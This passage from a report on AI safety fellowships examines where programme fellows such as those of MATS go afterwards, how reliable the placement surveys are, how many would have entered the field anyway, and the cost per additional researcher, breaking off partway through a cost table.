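This is weaker evidence against fellowships than it looks. The answers mostly concerned 2020 to 2022, when MATS had finished only its trial and one full-size cohort, so few of the people surveyed could have taken part. Bergal also warns that the team found respondents partly through organisations it funded, which may have skewed the results. And the survey asked about influences, not how people got their training or first job, so a student who decides to work on AI safety because of a university group and then learns to do research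 at MATS might name only the group.

The careers Bergal describes in the same article suggest that people usually need several kinds of support in turn. Adam Kaufman joined a student AI safety group at Harvard, met the head of Redwood Research at its retreat, applied to MATS, worked at Redwood as a fellow and stayed there. Kaufman considered both the student group and the placement necessary. Marius Hobbhahn had a grant to do safety research alongside a PhD before joining MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Hobbhahn says the grant removed the worry about whether the move was financially responsible, and that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

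Other people in the article entered the field without a fellowship. Neel Nanda did internships at three research groups, including one at DeepMind, before getting a job offer from Anthropic. Gabriel Wu went from a bootcamp to an internship at Redwood, then to another research non-profit and then to OpenAI. Of the nine careers Bergal describes in detail, four include a research fellowship. Bergal chose these careers to illustrate the value of this kind of programme, so the proportion can't be generalised to the whole field.

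Figures on how many staff at each organisation are former fellows would settle the question better than individual cases. If half of the researchers at Redwood, METR and Apollo were former fellows, fellowships would clearly be the main route into independent research organisations. The public evidence on those three consists of individual cases like Kaufman's. It also leaves out people who never attended a fellowship but whose jobs exist because former fellows founded the organisation. McAleese counted 19 staff at Apollo and 8 at Timaeus, an interpretability organisation that Kidd also lists as founded by former fellows, and many of them may have come by other routes.

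### The other routes

McAleese's lists show where people work, and much of the hiring does not depend on philanthropy. He counted 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, whose companies pay them. Another 135 or so worked for public bodies, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Roughly 130 were in university research groups, which people usually join through a PhD or a postdoctoral job. These three groups make up about a third of the people he counted.

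These employers also hire former fellows, so the three groups cannot simply be subtracted from the fellowships' share. One employee may have done a PhD, a fellowship and an internship before joining. A foundation that pays for a fellow whom a company or government then hires adds a researcher cheaply, unless the employer would otherwise have found and trained someone just as good at its own expense.

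Within philanthropy, the main alternative is to pay research organisations to hire and train their own staff. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood, told Bergal that Redwood and MATS represented two philosophies of how to produce more technical safety research. He thought it "very unclear" which was better, but said that MATS looked at least competitive. He has reasons to favour each side, since he runs Redwood and has recruited from MATS.

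Grants to individuals are much cheaper per person. Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn Independent AI Alignment Research* lists $19,231 for one researcher's independent work, less than half the cost Kidd gave for an additional fellow. Such grants suit people who can already work alone, and Hobbhahn's case suggests the two kinds of support can work well together.

Fellowships are therefore the largest organised source of supervised research experience in the field, and probably the most common one for people who enter technical research at non-profits. But the evidence does not show that they are the main way grant money becomes researchers. Most capacity-building money goes elsewhere, many researchers came through internships or doctoral programmes, and those who did a fellowship had usually benefited from other grant-funded programmes first.

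### Why a shortage of grantmakers favours large fellowships

Even if fellowships were no better than grants to individuals, a large funder would have reason to prefer them because they require fewer decisions. Bergal's team had 11 staff when she described its 2025 giving, which averaged about $13.6 million per staff member. Splitting the July 2025 payment to MATS into grants the size of Jermyn's would have required about 615 decisions. By funding MATS, the team needed to assess only one organisation, which then chose the people.

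Coefficient Giving has had trouble hiring more grantmakers. It advertised for some in spring 2026 and extended the deadline because too few people had applied. It expected to distribute around $1 billion of Good Ventures' money for AI work that year, and it expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. It explained that if it has one grantmaker fewer, the money that person would have directed usually stays in the bank for another year.

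A funder short of staff could still spend more by giving another $10 million to each of several organisations it already knows, including MATS. Coefficient Giving replies that even a renewal takes staff time, and that an organisation's good uses for more money can still fall below the foundation's standard for a grant. In practice, though, limited staff time and that standard both favour organisations like MATS. The funder already understands MATS's record, and MATS can use a larger grant to add places without creating a new programme.

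Delegating the choice is also risky. Coefficient Giving loses about $20,000 if it misjudges one independent researcher, but if MATS's admissions tests select for the wrong skills, the mistake affects hundreds of places, and applicants whom MATS turns down have fewer other funders to try. MATS also gets 96% of its cash from one source, so it would struggle to replace the money if the foundation changed its mind about fellowships.

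The programmes are also short of experienced staff. According to 80,000 Hours, one round of the IAPS policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Kairos similarly found that most participants in its Pathfinder Fellowship, which trains people to build university AI safety groups, have gone on to research instead. Bergal thinks many of the people research organisations now hire would do more good by starting or joining organisations that train others.

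## Where do fellows go afterwards?

MATS reports that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Other fellowships with published figures report broadly similar shares, so most former fellows seem to stay in the field. But "working in AI safety" includes doing research alone on a grant, studying for a doctorate and founding a start-up, as well as having a job at a safety organisation. In one group that MATS followed up, 61% worked on AI safety full time, but only 6% worked for a technical safety organisation. Somewhere between 1% and 10% of fellows went on to help companies make AI more capable.

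### MATS's headline figures

The share of fellows who go on to work on AI safety used to be higher. When recruiting for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS reported that 80% of the people who finished before 2025 worked on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them were at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and Redwood Research, and 10% had co-founded start-ups that were still active. MATS had taken about 300 fellows by then, so roughly two thirds worked at an organisation and about 30 had co-founded a start-up.

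The fall from 80% to 75% may not mean that people are leaving the field, because the newer figure includes fellows who finished in 2025 and have had less time to find work. If 80% of the 300 earlier fellows are still in the field, and the 75% applies to the 446 fellows MATS had counted when it advertised the summer 2026 programme, then about 95 of the 146 newer fellows, or 65%, work in AI safety. This estimate is rough because both percentages are rounded, but it suggests that the share working in the field is so far lower among recent fellows than among earlier ones.

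MATS doesn't explain what the 75% includes or how it was counted. The best clue is its 2024 reply to a reader who asked how many fellows had gone to AI companies. MATS said that its survey data were incomplete and that it was separately finding out where every former fellow worked, usually from public information. If the later figures come from that effort, they improve on the survey by including people who didn't answer it. But someone still has to decide whether each job counts as AI safety, and online profiles may be out of date for people who recently left the field.

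### The 2024 survey

In early to mid 2024, 72 people from MATS's first four programmes answered a survey about their careers, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping an AI system safe even if its goals are wrong). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. The remaining fifth gave other answers.

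These categories are loose, as some respondents' own descriptions show. One was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and continuing research from MATS. Another was working on a project at AI Safety Camp, which is itself a training programme. A third had a postdoctoral job on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Any of the three could have chosen an alignment category, depending on how they read the question.

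Fewer than half of the former fellows replied to the survey, so the true placement rate could lie anywhere in a wide range. MATS had about 157 former fellows at the time, and 85 of them did not reply. Of those who did, 56 were in the two alignment categories. The placement rate would be 36% (56 of 157) if all 85 had left the field, and 90% (141 of 157) if all 85 had stayed.

Both extremes are implausible, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so 78% is probably too high for that date. For the overall rate to be 75%, about 62 of the 85 people who didn't reply, or 73%, would have to work in AI safety. So if MATS's current figure is based on looking everyone up, and the early cohorts are typical, the people who didn't reply were nearly as likely to work in AI safety as those who did.

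Just over half (54%) of respondents to the MATS survey had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. That suggests about a third of all respondents had taken a job this way. When asked what would help them now, 39% wanted job recommendations and 46% wanted introductions to possible collaborators.

Independent research may often be a temporary stage. More than a third of the people in the survey's two alignment categories were doing it. By the time MATS gave the 80% figure, more than 200 of the roughly 240 people in the field were at organisations, so at most a sixth were doing independent research or anything else. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two counts used different methods and the later one includes more cohorts. But it fits what some respondents wrote about working alone. One called it "incredibly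 grueling and lonesome", and another found short-term grants too stressful to continue with.

### Five months after an extension

MATS also followed up the fellows who stayed on after the winter 2023-24 programme for a four-month extension, which ran from April to July 2024, mostly in London or remotely. Fifty people applied, and the 36 who got in needed outside funding. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of the 36.

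Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full time on AI safety, and four (22%) were doing some safety-related work. By type of position, six were independent researchers, four were doing a PhD, one worked for a technical safety organisation, and one was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety. Three (17%) had no job.

That leaves three people unclassified. One may be the fellow who had co-founded a new organisation, Decode Research. MATS reports elsewhere in the same review that about 17% had found work at established organisations, which would be three people rather than one. The extra two may have joined organisations that MATS doesn't class as technical safety groups. One fellow, for example, took a technical job outside safety at a leading AI company.

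The results fell far short of what the fellows had hoped for. Towards the end of the extension, almost all of the 16 fellows surveyed wanted to join an existing safety organisation as their first or second choice. MATS could identify only one who clearly did. It found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and succeeded, although several had tried. Those who wanted to go into academia did better. Two people who wanted a PhD place got one or returned to one they already had.

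With a sample of 18, one person changes the result by six percentage points. If none of the 18 fellows who didn't respond worked full time on AI safety, the rate for the whole group would be 31%, and if all of them did, it would be 81%. Five months is also a short time to find a research job. But these fellows had passed a second round of selection, so one might expect them to do better than the average MATS fellow.

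MATS saw the three fellows' unemployment as partly its own failure. It attributed their difficulties to a lack of backup plans, the jump from a supervised programme to an industry job, and in some cases too little technical skill or research experience. It planned to offer more career coaching and to identify fellows at risk earlier. Competition for a small number of posts was another cause, and a later section looks at why employers hire so few junior researchers.

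### Why so few of them work for safety organisations

The gap between 61% and 6% comes mainly from what each number includes. People count as working in AI safety if that is the subject of their work, whoever pays for it. Of the 18 fellows, six worked independently, four were doctoral students and only one was at a technical safety organisation. Founders also count, as do safety researchers at AI companies and government institutes, although none of them would necessarily count as staff of a "technical safety organisation".

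Placement figures depend partly on when they are collected. Someone who has just finished a fellowship can call themselves an independent researcher the same day, but getting a job requires an opening, an application and several rounds of interviews. Figures from soon after a programme will therefore include many independent researchers, and later ones should include more employees.

What fellows do afterwards affects how much a funder spends on each researcher. A fellow who takes a job and one who becomes an independent researcher count equally towards the placement rate, but the independent researcher will need further philanthropic money every year and has no employer to provide supervision. If a fellow goes on to a PhD, a university may pay for several years of supervised research.

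The extension further complicates the count, because including fellows who are still on it would mean treating a MATS stipend as a placement. MATS's survey from the third quarter of 2025 shows the problem. It had 123 replies, and about a third of the 106 that MATS could match to a cohort came from summer 2025, whose main programme had only just ended. The survey table implies that about 95% of the 106 were at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a leading AI company. The two categories must overlap heavily, and the 81% figure is hard to believe. The survey adds little to the 2024 results, since MATS warns that engaged and successful people were more likely to reply and treats the findings as an upper limit.

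### Fellows who do another fellowship

Some fellows go on to another fellowship. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* measures how often this happens, using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes that he thinks could lead directly to a job. Seven of the programmes appeared earlier in this report: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, IAPS, PIBBSS and Apart. Of the other two, Talos concentrates on placing people in European policy and Tarbell on placing them in journalism.

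Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one after, so 13 had done both.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
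| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |

ERA fellows were twice as likely to do another fellowship after ERA as before it, while MATS fellows were twice as likely to do one before MATS as after. People seem to use ERA as a step towards other programmes and MATS as a last step before a job. The most common combinations were MATS and SPAR, and GovAI and ERA, with 13 people each. Percentages for small programmes mean little, since a third of IAPS's 12 fellows is only four people.

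Clay thought it didn't seem "enormously efficient" for more than 10% of fellows to go on to another fellowship. One reader compared this to undergraduates doing several internships before they graduate, and reported that on average 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS. Changing careers may take some people six months rather than three. But another reader wondered how many people come back mainly for the money. Individual grants would support those people more cheaply.

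The true share of repeat fellows is probably above 21.5%. Clay points out that people may not list less prestigious programmes on LinkedIn. The current fellows in the dataset also haven't had a chance to do another fellowship yet. The data still give a rough idea of the double counting in the projection of 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship places for 2026. If 12.4% of those places go to people who have already done a fellowship, about 1,750 to 2,200 go to newcomers.

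Clay also estimated that about 80% of the former fellows still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. This matches MATS's figure but doesn't strongly confirm it. Clay used AI tools to extract the job information, then judged by eye whether each job counted, without a formal definition. He describes the result as only roughly right. The dataset covers perhaps a third to a half of all former fellows, including 218 of the 446 that MATS counted. People who have left AI safety may no longer mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which would raise the percentage. Some senior people may also have removed it to get fewer unsolicited messages, which would lower the percentage. If MATS also relied on public profiles, its figure could have the same biases.

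### GovAI, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows

GovAI applies a stricter test than MATS. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, which include AI safety work outside governance. GovAI's rate would be higher under MATS's definition, so the 60% figure doesn't show that GovAI places fewer of its fellows than MATS does. The figure is also easier to interpret than a share of everyone who has ever taken part, because it is measured a year after each fellow finishes.

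Some of GovAI's 2025 fellows have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, some to think tanks such as the Institute for Law and AI, and some to companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI has built its first full database of former fellows' careers, which should let it compare cohorts in future.

Constellation reports that over 80% of the first Astra cohort now work full time in AI safety roles. The cohort took part in early 2024, so its members have had much longer to find jobs than the MATS fellows in the extension follow-up. The figure is also stricter than one that includes part-time or spare-time research. Employers include Redwood, METR, the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

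Some Astra fellows created their own jobs. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through the fellowship, on a scenario that became *AI 2027*. They later co-founded the AI Futures Project. Astra is now longer, so the first cohort's careers may not be a good guide to those of later cohorts.

Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those from past cohorts then joined the company full time to work on AI safety. Anthropic says many more now do full-time safety work elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. The overall placement rate must therefore be higher.

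That is still a high rate for one employer. If 150 of the fellows had finished by then, Anthropic would have hired more than 50 of them, more than half as many as the 90 technical safety staff McAleese counted across four AI companies. He may have missed some staff, and Anthropic may define safety work more broadly than he does, but the fellowship has probably become one of the company's main sources of safety researchers.

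This contrasts sharply with the MATS extension group, in which nobody clearly succeeded in a plan to join a leading AI company. Companies have hired more since 2024, and Anthropic's fellowship is much harder to get into, but the design of the fellowship also matters. Anthropic fellows work under people who could become their colleagues. A MATS fellow whose mentor works at a small non-profit or a university may do equally good research without anyone nearby who has a job to offer.

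### Do fellowships staff AI companies' capabilities work?

Some critics worry that fellowships train people in machine learning and introduce them to AI companies, which then employ them to build more powerful systems. In the 2024 MATS survey, only one person in 72 worked on capabilities, but other estimates are higher.

| Estimate | In AI safety | In capabilities or other non-safety work at AI companies | Safety workers for each of the others |
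|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 56 people | 1 person | 56 |
| The same survey with two late replies | 56 people | 3 people | 19 |
| Clay's dataset | about 80% | about 4.5% | 18 |
| MATS career data, cited in 2026 | – | – | 8 |

The survey figure depends on a handful of people. MATS originally published 7%, based on five people. It then removed two who had not completed the programme in the period covered, and two more who had answered in September 2024, after the cut-off. Counting the two late respondents would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS says this would be misleading, because several other people also replied late and their answers would have to be included. Respondents also classified themselves. Those on safety teams at AI companies generally chose alignment, and a few chose both alignment and capabilities.

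Clay gave the 4.5% figure, about 30 people, in answer to a reader's question. It covers everyone at a leading AI company who was not explicitly on a safety team, so it may include people in policy, security or operations. It may also include safety researchers with general job titles. One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", to work on alignment under Evan Hubinger. If LinkedIn showed only that title, Clay could easily have counted this person among the 4.5%. On the other hand, the estimate would miss anyone doing capabilities work at a start-up or a university.

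The eight-to-one ratio comes from a comment under Bergal's article, evidently by a MATS staff member, that cites the programme's long-term career data. It includes only people with jobs, so independent researchers aren't counted on the safety side. Applying the same rule to the 2024 survey lowers its ratio from 56 to one to 35 to one, or from 19 to about 12 if late replies are included. Most of the remaining difference could come from later cohorts and from people who didn't answer surveys, since someone who has moved to capabilities work may be reluctant to tell MATS.

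If 75% of former fellows work in AI safety, a ratio of eight in safety to one in capabilities means that up to 9% work on capabilities. For the 446 fellows of the first eight cohorts, that would be up to about 40 people, or five per cohort.

If eight fellows go into safety for every one who goes into capabilities, a programme does more harm than good only if each capabilities researcher cancels out the work of more than eight safety researchers. Critics can argue that this is possible, because a few very able people can greatly speed up AI progress, which leaves less time to solve safety problems. Their strongest example is the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which some of them attribute partly to earlier efforts to interest talented people in AI risk. If those efforts were responsible for even one of these companies, the harm could outweigh the good done by hundreds of ordinary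 careers in safety.

Defenders answer that anyone who blames movement-building for the AI companies must also credit it with the field that now studies AI's risks. They also argue that AI now attracts so much commercial money that a few more researchers will hardly change the pace of development. The second argument is stronger for future fellowships, however one judges past movement-building.

Ryan Kidd set out the programme's reply in 2023, when MATS estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety would offset 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers. MATS reasoned that safety had more easy problems left to solve and that most capabilities researchers did work of little consequence, such as image generation. On this view, the nine capabilities researchers among every 100 former fellows would cancel out only one or two of the 75 in safety. The more recent comment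 that gives the eight-to-one ratio suggests that one safety researcher may offset about 100 capabilities researchers.

These exchange rates are opinions, and the argument about typical researchers has a weakness, because a former fellow hired by Anthropic or OpenAI to work on capabilities is unlikely to be typical and would probably work on some of the most advanced models in the world. Still, Kidd's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of at least 40 to reach the break-even point of eight safety researchers for each capabilities hire.

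Another common defence compares the sizes of the two fields. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each. Capabilities grows by 5% and safety by 50%, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10 to 7. That is reassuring if the danger depends on the ratio, but if it depends on how soon powerful systems arrive, the extra 500 capabilities researchers still bring that date forward.

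Kidd also argued that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway. The typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. If that is right, many of the fellows who went into capabilities would have done so without MATS, but MATS can also take less credit for some of its successes.

Finally, Kidd pointed to features of MATS that put off people who mainly wanted a career in AI. It advertised mostly through AI safety channels, paid much less than an industry internship, required knowledge equivalent to an introductory safety course, and set demanding application questions. Several of these filters have since weakened. The application form is shorter, applicants don't need previous experience in AI safety, and the monthly stipend for summer 2027 is over 40% higher than in summer 2023. In 2023, Kidd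 thought even one to five capabilities researchers per cohort was very unlikely, but the eight-to-one ratio implies about five.

Mentors in MATS's winter 2023-24 cohort rated each fellow's commitment to reducing AI risk out of 10, where 5 described someone who might switch focus if the work became too inconvenient. The median was 8, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. But these ratings describe fellows during a programme that selects for concern about AI risk, and MATS's staff acknowledged that fellows who join AI companies may change their views or find it hard to speak up there.

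Which jobs count as safety work could matter more than any of these numbers. Research that makes today's models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful and profitable, so some critics would count part of it as capabilities work. If 75 of every 100 former fellows work in safety and nine in capabilities, reclassifying a fifth of the safety jobs as capabilities changes the totals to 60 and 24, and the ratio falls from about eight to 2.5. One critic of capacity-building suggests judging programmes by the incentives at the places they send people to, particularly whether those places reward building more powerful AI. By that test, fellows hired by Anthropic would count against its fellowship even if they work on safety.

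## How many would have entered the field without a fellowship?

Nobody has published a measurement of this for any AI safety fellowship. The indirect evidence suggests that half or more of the former fellows now working in AI safety would have entered the field anyway, though often later. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, Astra, ERA and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group.

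### Why a placement rate can't answer the question

MATS offered places to about one in twenty applicants for summer 2026, and it looked for people with research experience and technical skill. Such people have good prospects with or without a fellowship, so a placement rate of 75% doesn't show how many of them work in AI safety because of MATS. If 60% would have ended up in the field anyway, MATS added 15 percentage points, and if only 10% would have, it added 65.

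Fellows' applications partly predict whether they will publish after the programme. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* compares fellows who later published with fellows who didn't, in four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Given one fellow from each group, a model using only application data would pick out the one who published 72 to 78% of the time, against 50% by chance. These figures are probably too high, because the model was tested on the same small groups used to build it. For summer 2024, the uncertainty range was 54% to 88%. In the two most recent cohorts, the best single predictor was the score reviewers gave for previous publications, so fellows' later publishing is partly a continuation of what they were doing before the programme.

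A fellowship can bring someone into the field who would otherwise have done different work, bring someone in sooner, or make someone a better researcher. The placement rate doesn't separate these effects, and it includes people for whom the fellowship made no difference. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't try to be the deciding factor in every hire. By that standard, MATS can succeed with people who would have entered the field eventually, but its success with them depends on how many months sooner they enter.

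Even if a fellow wouldn't have entered the field without a fellowship, the field gains little if an equally good candidate would have taken the same job. In MATS's late 2025 survey of former fellows, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A better CV or reference mainly helps a fellow compete against other applicants, although it can also help an employer choose better. According to Thomas-Walters, none of the 17 programmes had published evidence on whether someone else would have filled the job. The closest evidence came from 80,000 Hours, which said that in 15 of its headhunting cases the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

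### What fellows say about themselves

In the 2024 survey of 72 former fellows, 78% told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is a much weaker claim than that they would not have entered the field, because the question was about publications, most commonly forum posts, and the 78% includes fellows who answered only "possibly".

Fewer fellows reported the other two effects. Ten per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. Only 8% said it had made the publication much better. The figures for speed may be too low, because someone who thinks a paper would never have existed without MATS has little reason to say it came out sooner.

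Some also mentioned downsides. One former machine learning engineer said they might have improved more as an engineer in their old job. Another said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding in MATS's report, because people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. But someone might accept no pay because they think they need the mentor and the contacts. The answer is therefore weaker evidence that some fellows didn't need the programme than that MATS could have paid them less.

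Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023-24 cohort what they would have done without MATS, and fellows could give more than one answer. 24% might have done alignment research alone and 13% might have done it with a mentor, so up to 37% thought they might have been doing such research that winter. Another 21% might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% might have taken classes. Some people in these last two groups would presumably have moved into AI safety later, so more fellows would probably have entered the field eventually than would have been doing alignment research that winter.

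Founders make the strongest claims. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, which is credible because Hobbhahn developed its research agenda and found its first staff there. But in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Hobbhahn also credits an earlier personal grant, encouragement from people in the San Francisco Bay Area and the philanthropists who provided the starting capital. If each of these was necessary, each funder could truthfully claim that Apollo depended on its support, and adding up those claims would count Apollo several times.

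Jesse Hoogland thought that something like the agenda at Timaeus would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS probably brought it forward by more than a year.

People can also be wrong about how much a programme helped them. NextBillion, a website about business and development, published an account of an advice service for farmers that was evaluated with both a survey and a randomised trial. In the survey, more farmers recommended the service than criticised it. In the trial, it failed to increase their knowledge of good farming practice, which was its main aim.

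### Coefficient Giving's survey of influences

In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, only 2% of the 329 respondents named SERI MATS among their four main influences, but 60% named a programme or organisation that the funder's capacity-building team supported. Respondents wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and some named influences such as a partner or their own curiosity. The 2% was six people, which is quite a lot for a programme that only about 40 people had completed by the end of 2022.

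The funder had an interest in the result, since it ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges that this may have led people to think of programmes the funder supported. Recruiting some respondents through organisations that do capacity-building work would also tend to raise the 60% figure.

The survey also mostly missed people who went through the same programmes and then left the field, and people the programmes had rejected. So it can show what successful entrants remember as important, but not how often a programme changes someone's career.

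An influence can also matter by speeding up someone's path into the field, even if it isn't decisive. Catherine Brewer, now at Coefficient Giving, thought that knowing people at Oxford who already worried about AI brought her interest forward by about six months. That led to a summer at ERA and then a GovAI fellowship. Julian Hazell, also at Coefficient Giving, would probably have found a way into AI governance anyway, but said that a grant and the GovAI fellowship made it happen much faster.

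### An outside estimate for AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams under a research mentor for a few weeks. It is the only one of the 17 audited programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) concludes that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers when they otherwise would not have. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclosed that Arb's directors had attended the camp.

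A search for 101 people from three camps found 21 who had published work on AI since the camp, not counting their camp project, and nothing before it. Eight of them (7.9% of the 101) had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, so the camp plausibly redirected their careers.

A separate survey of participants from all the camps drew 24 replies. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, it was pivotal for 1.6% of all participants.

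Seventeen of the 24 (71%) worked on AI safety, at least as a side project. That is close to MATS's placement rate, but at most four of the 17, about a quarter, considered the camp pivotal. If the same ratio held at MATS, about three quarters of the fellows in the field would have entered it anyway. That share could be lower because MATS trains people for much longer, or higher because it admits people who are already further along.

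### How well does selection predict performance?

The evidence suggests that MATS can't identify the best applicants with much precision, which makes those it rejected a better comparison group than they would otherwise be.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, part of an unsigned set of analyses from May 2026, concludes that application data account for less than 25% of the variation in how mentors rated their fellows. But the cohort figures are 8% for winter 2024-25, 34% for summer 2025 and 26% for winter 2026, so two of the three are above 25%.

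Those two figures are probably inflated. The calculation included fewer than 70 fellows from each cohort, and the model for the later two cohorts used at least seven pieces of information about each fellow. With so few people, seven irrelevant ones would appear to explain 11 to 13% of the variation by chance. "At most about a quarter" is therefore a reasonable summary, though it doesn't match the published numbers.

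In three cohorts, applicants with higher scores on a coding test were more likely to get into MATS, but MATS found almost no relationship between the scores and mentors' later ratings. The ratings cover only people MATS admitted, and the test might well distinguish them from the weakest applicants. The ratings are also a rough measure of performance, because mentors who rate someone highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on all of them.

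Experienced researchers' first impressions are also unreliable. In LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), an anonymous senior researcher rated 60 junior people on how they had seemed at a first meeting and how they seemed later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale where most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who later seemed most promising had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory, so the real errors may have been larger. Ratings this imprecise can still separate strong applicants from weak ones, but they can't reliably rank applicants near the admission cutoff.

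### Comparing fellows with the waiting list

This imprecision makes a better test possible. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the acceptance line with those just below it and checking who works full time on AI safety eighteen months later. Much of that information is public, so the comparison wouldn't depend on who answers a survey.

The usual version of this method, which tests for a jump in outcomes at a cut-off score, wouldn't work with MATS's own application score for summer 2026. MATS used the score to decide who reached the final stage, but mentors chose almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of that group. Applicants just above the cut-off were therefore hardly more likely to get a place than those just below it.

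The waiting list offers a better comparison because mentors had judged everyone on it worth ranking. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 189 ranked applicants for summer 2026, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on the waiting list. Using the round figure of 120 offers, and assuming that about 75% of people in each group end up in AI safety, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

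√(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/120 + 1/63)) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

The usual standard for a study is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one when none exists. Meeting it requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 19 percentage points.

If 75% of fellows work in AI safety and the gap is 19 points, then 56% of the waiting list do too, and about three quarters of the placed fellows would have entered the field anyway. One cohort would therefore be enough to detect any larger effect, but not to measure it precisely. If half of the placed fellows would have entered anyway, the results would still be compatible with any share from about 30% to 70%. Combining three cohorts of this size would reduce the detectable gap to about 11 points.

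Several things would bias the comparison:

- Mentors preferred the people who got offers, so some of the gap would reflect real differences in ability.
- Some people on the waiting list will get in later or join another fellowship, which makes the gap smaller. If a fifth of them did so and benefited equally, a true effect of 37.5 points would look like 30.
- Others may give up. LawrenceC had spoken to a few people who abandoned AI safety after SERI MATS and a Redwood bootcamp rejected them. That would widen the gap without any benefit from the fellowship.

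Applicants rejected by one fellowship probably often join another. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* describes how its author applied to every open fellowship and received several rejections before MATS accepted them. People also reapply to the same programme. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that for summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. For these applicants, a rejection may delay entry into the field by a year rather than lead to a different career.

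We would also learn little about the best fellows from the comparison. A commenter who selects participants for ML4Good, another AI safety training programme, replied to Thomas-Walters that its top three participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that none of those three is near the acceptance line. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The waiting list is still the right group to study for a funder deciding whether to pay for more places, because those places would go to people like those on it.

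Choosing at random among strong applicants would remove most of the bias. Malengo, which helps students move to Germany, is running such a trial and has reported early results for 318 applicants, 157 of whom got into the programme (Malengo, 2025). Kidd objects that MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and that results would take 6 to 18 months when the field may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities. Neither objection applies to looking up past applicants, though a programme would need their consent or another legal basis for using their data.

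ML4Good says it aims to follow up with rejected applicants from its next cohort. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times. The funder may therefore have better evidence than anyone else, but it hasn't published those investigations.

### The cost of each additional researcher

The cost per additional researcher depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship, and that number is missing. The table starts from the earlier estimates of $76,000 per person placed for the twelve-week programme alone and $122,000 to $168,000 with the extension. It assumes that 75 of every 100 fellows end up in AI safety.

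| Share of placed fellows who would have come anyway | Additional researchers per 100 fellows | Cost of each, twelve weeks only | Cost of each, with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | $76,000 | $122,000 to $168,000 |
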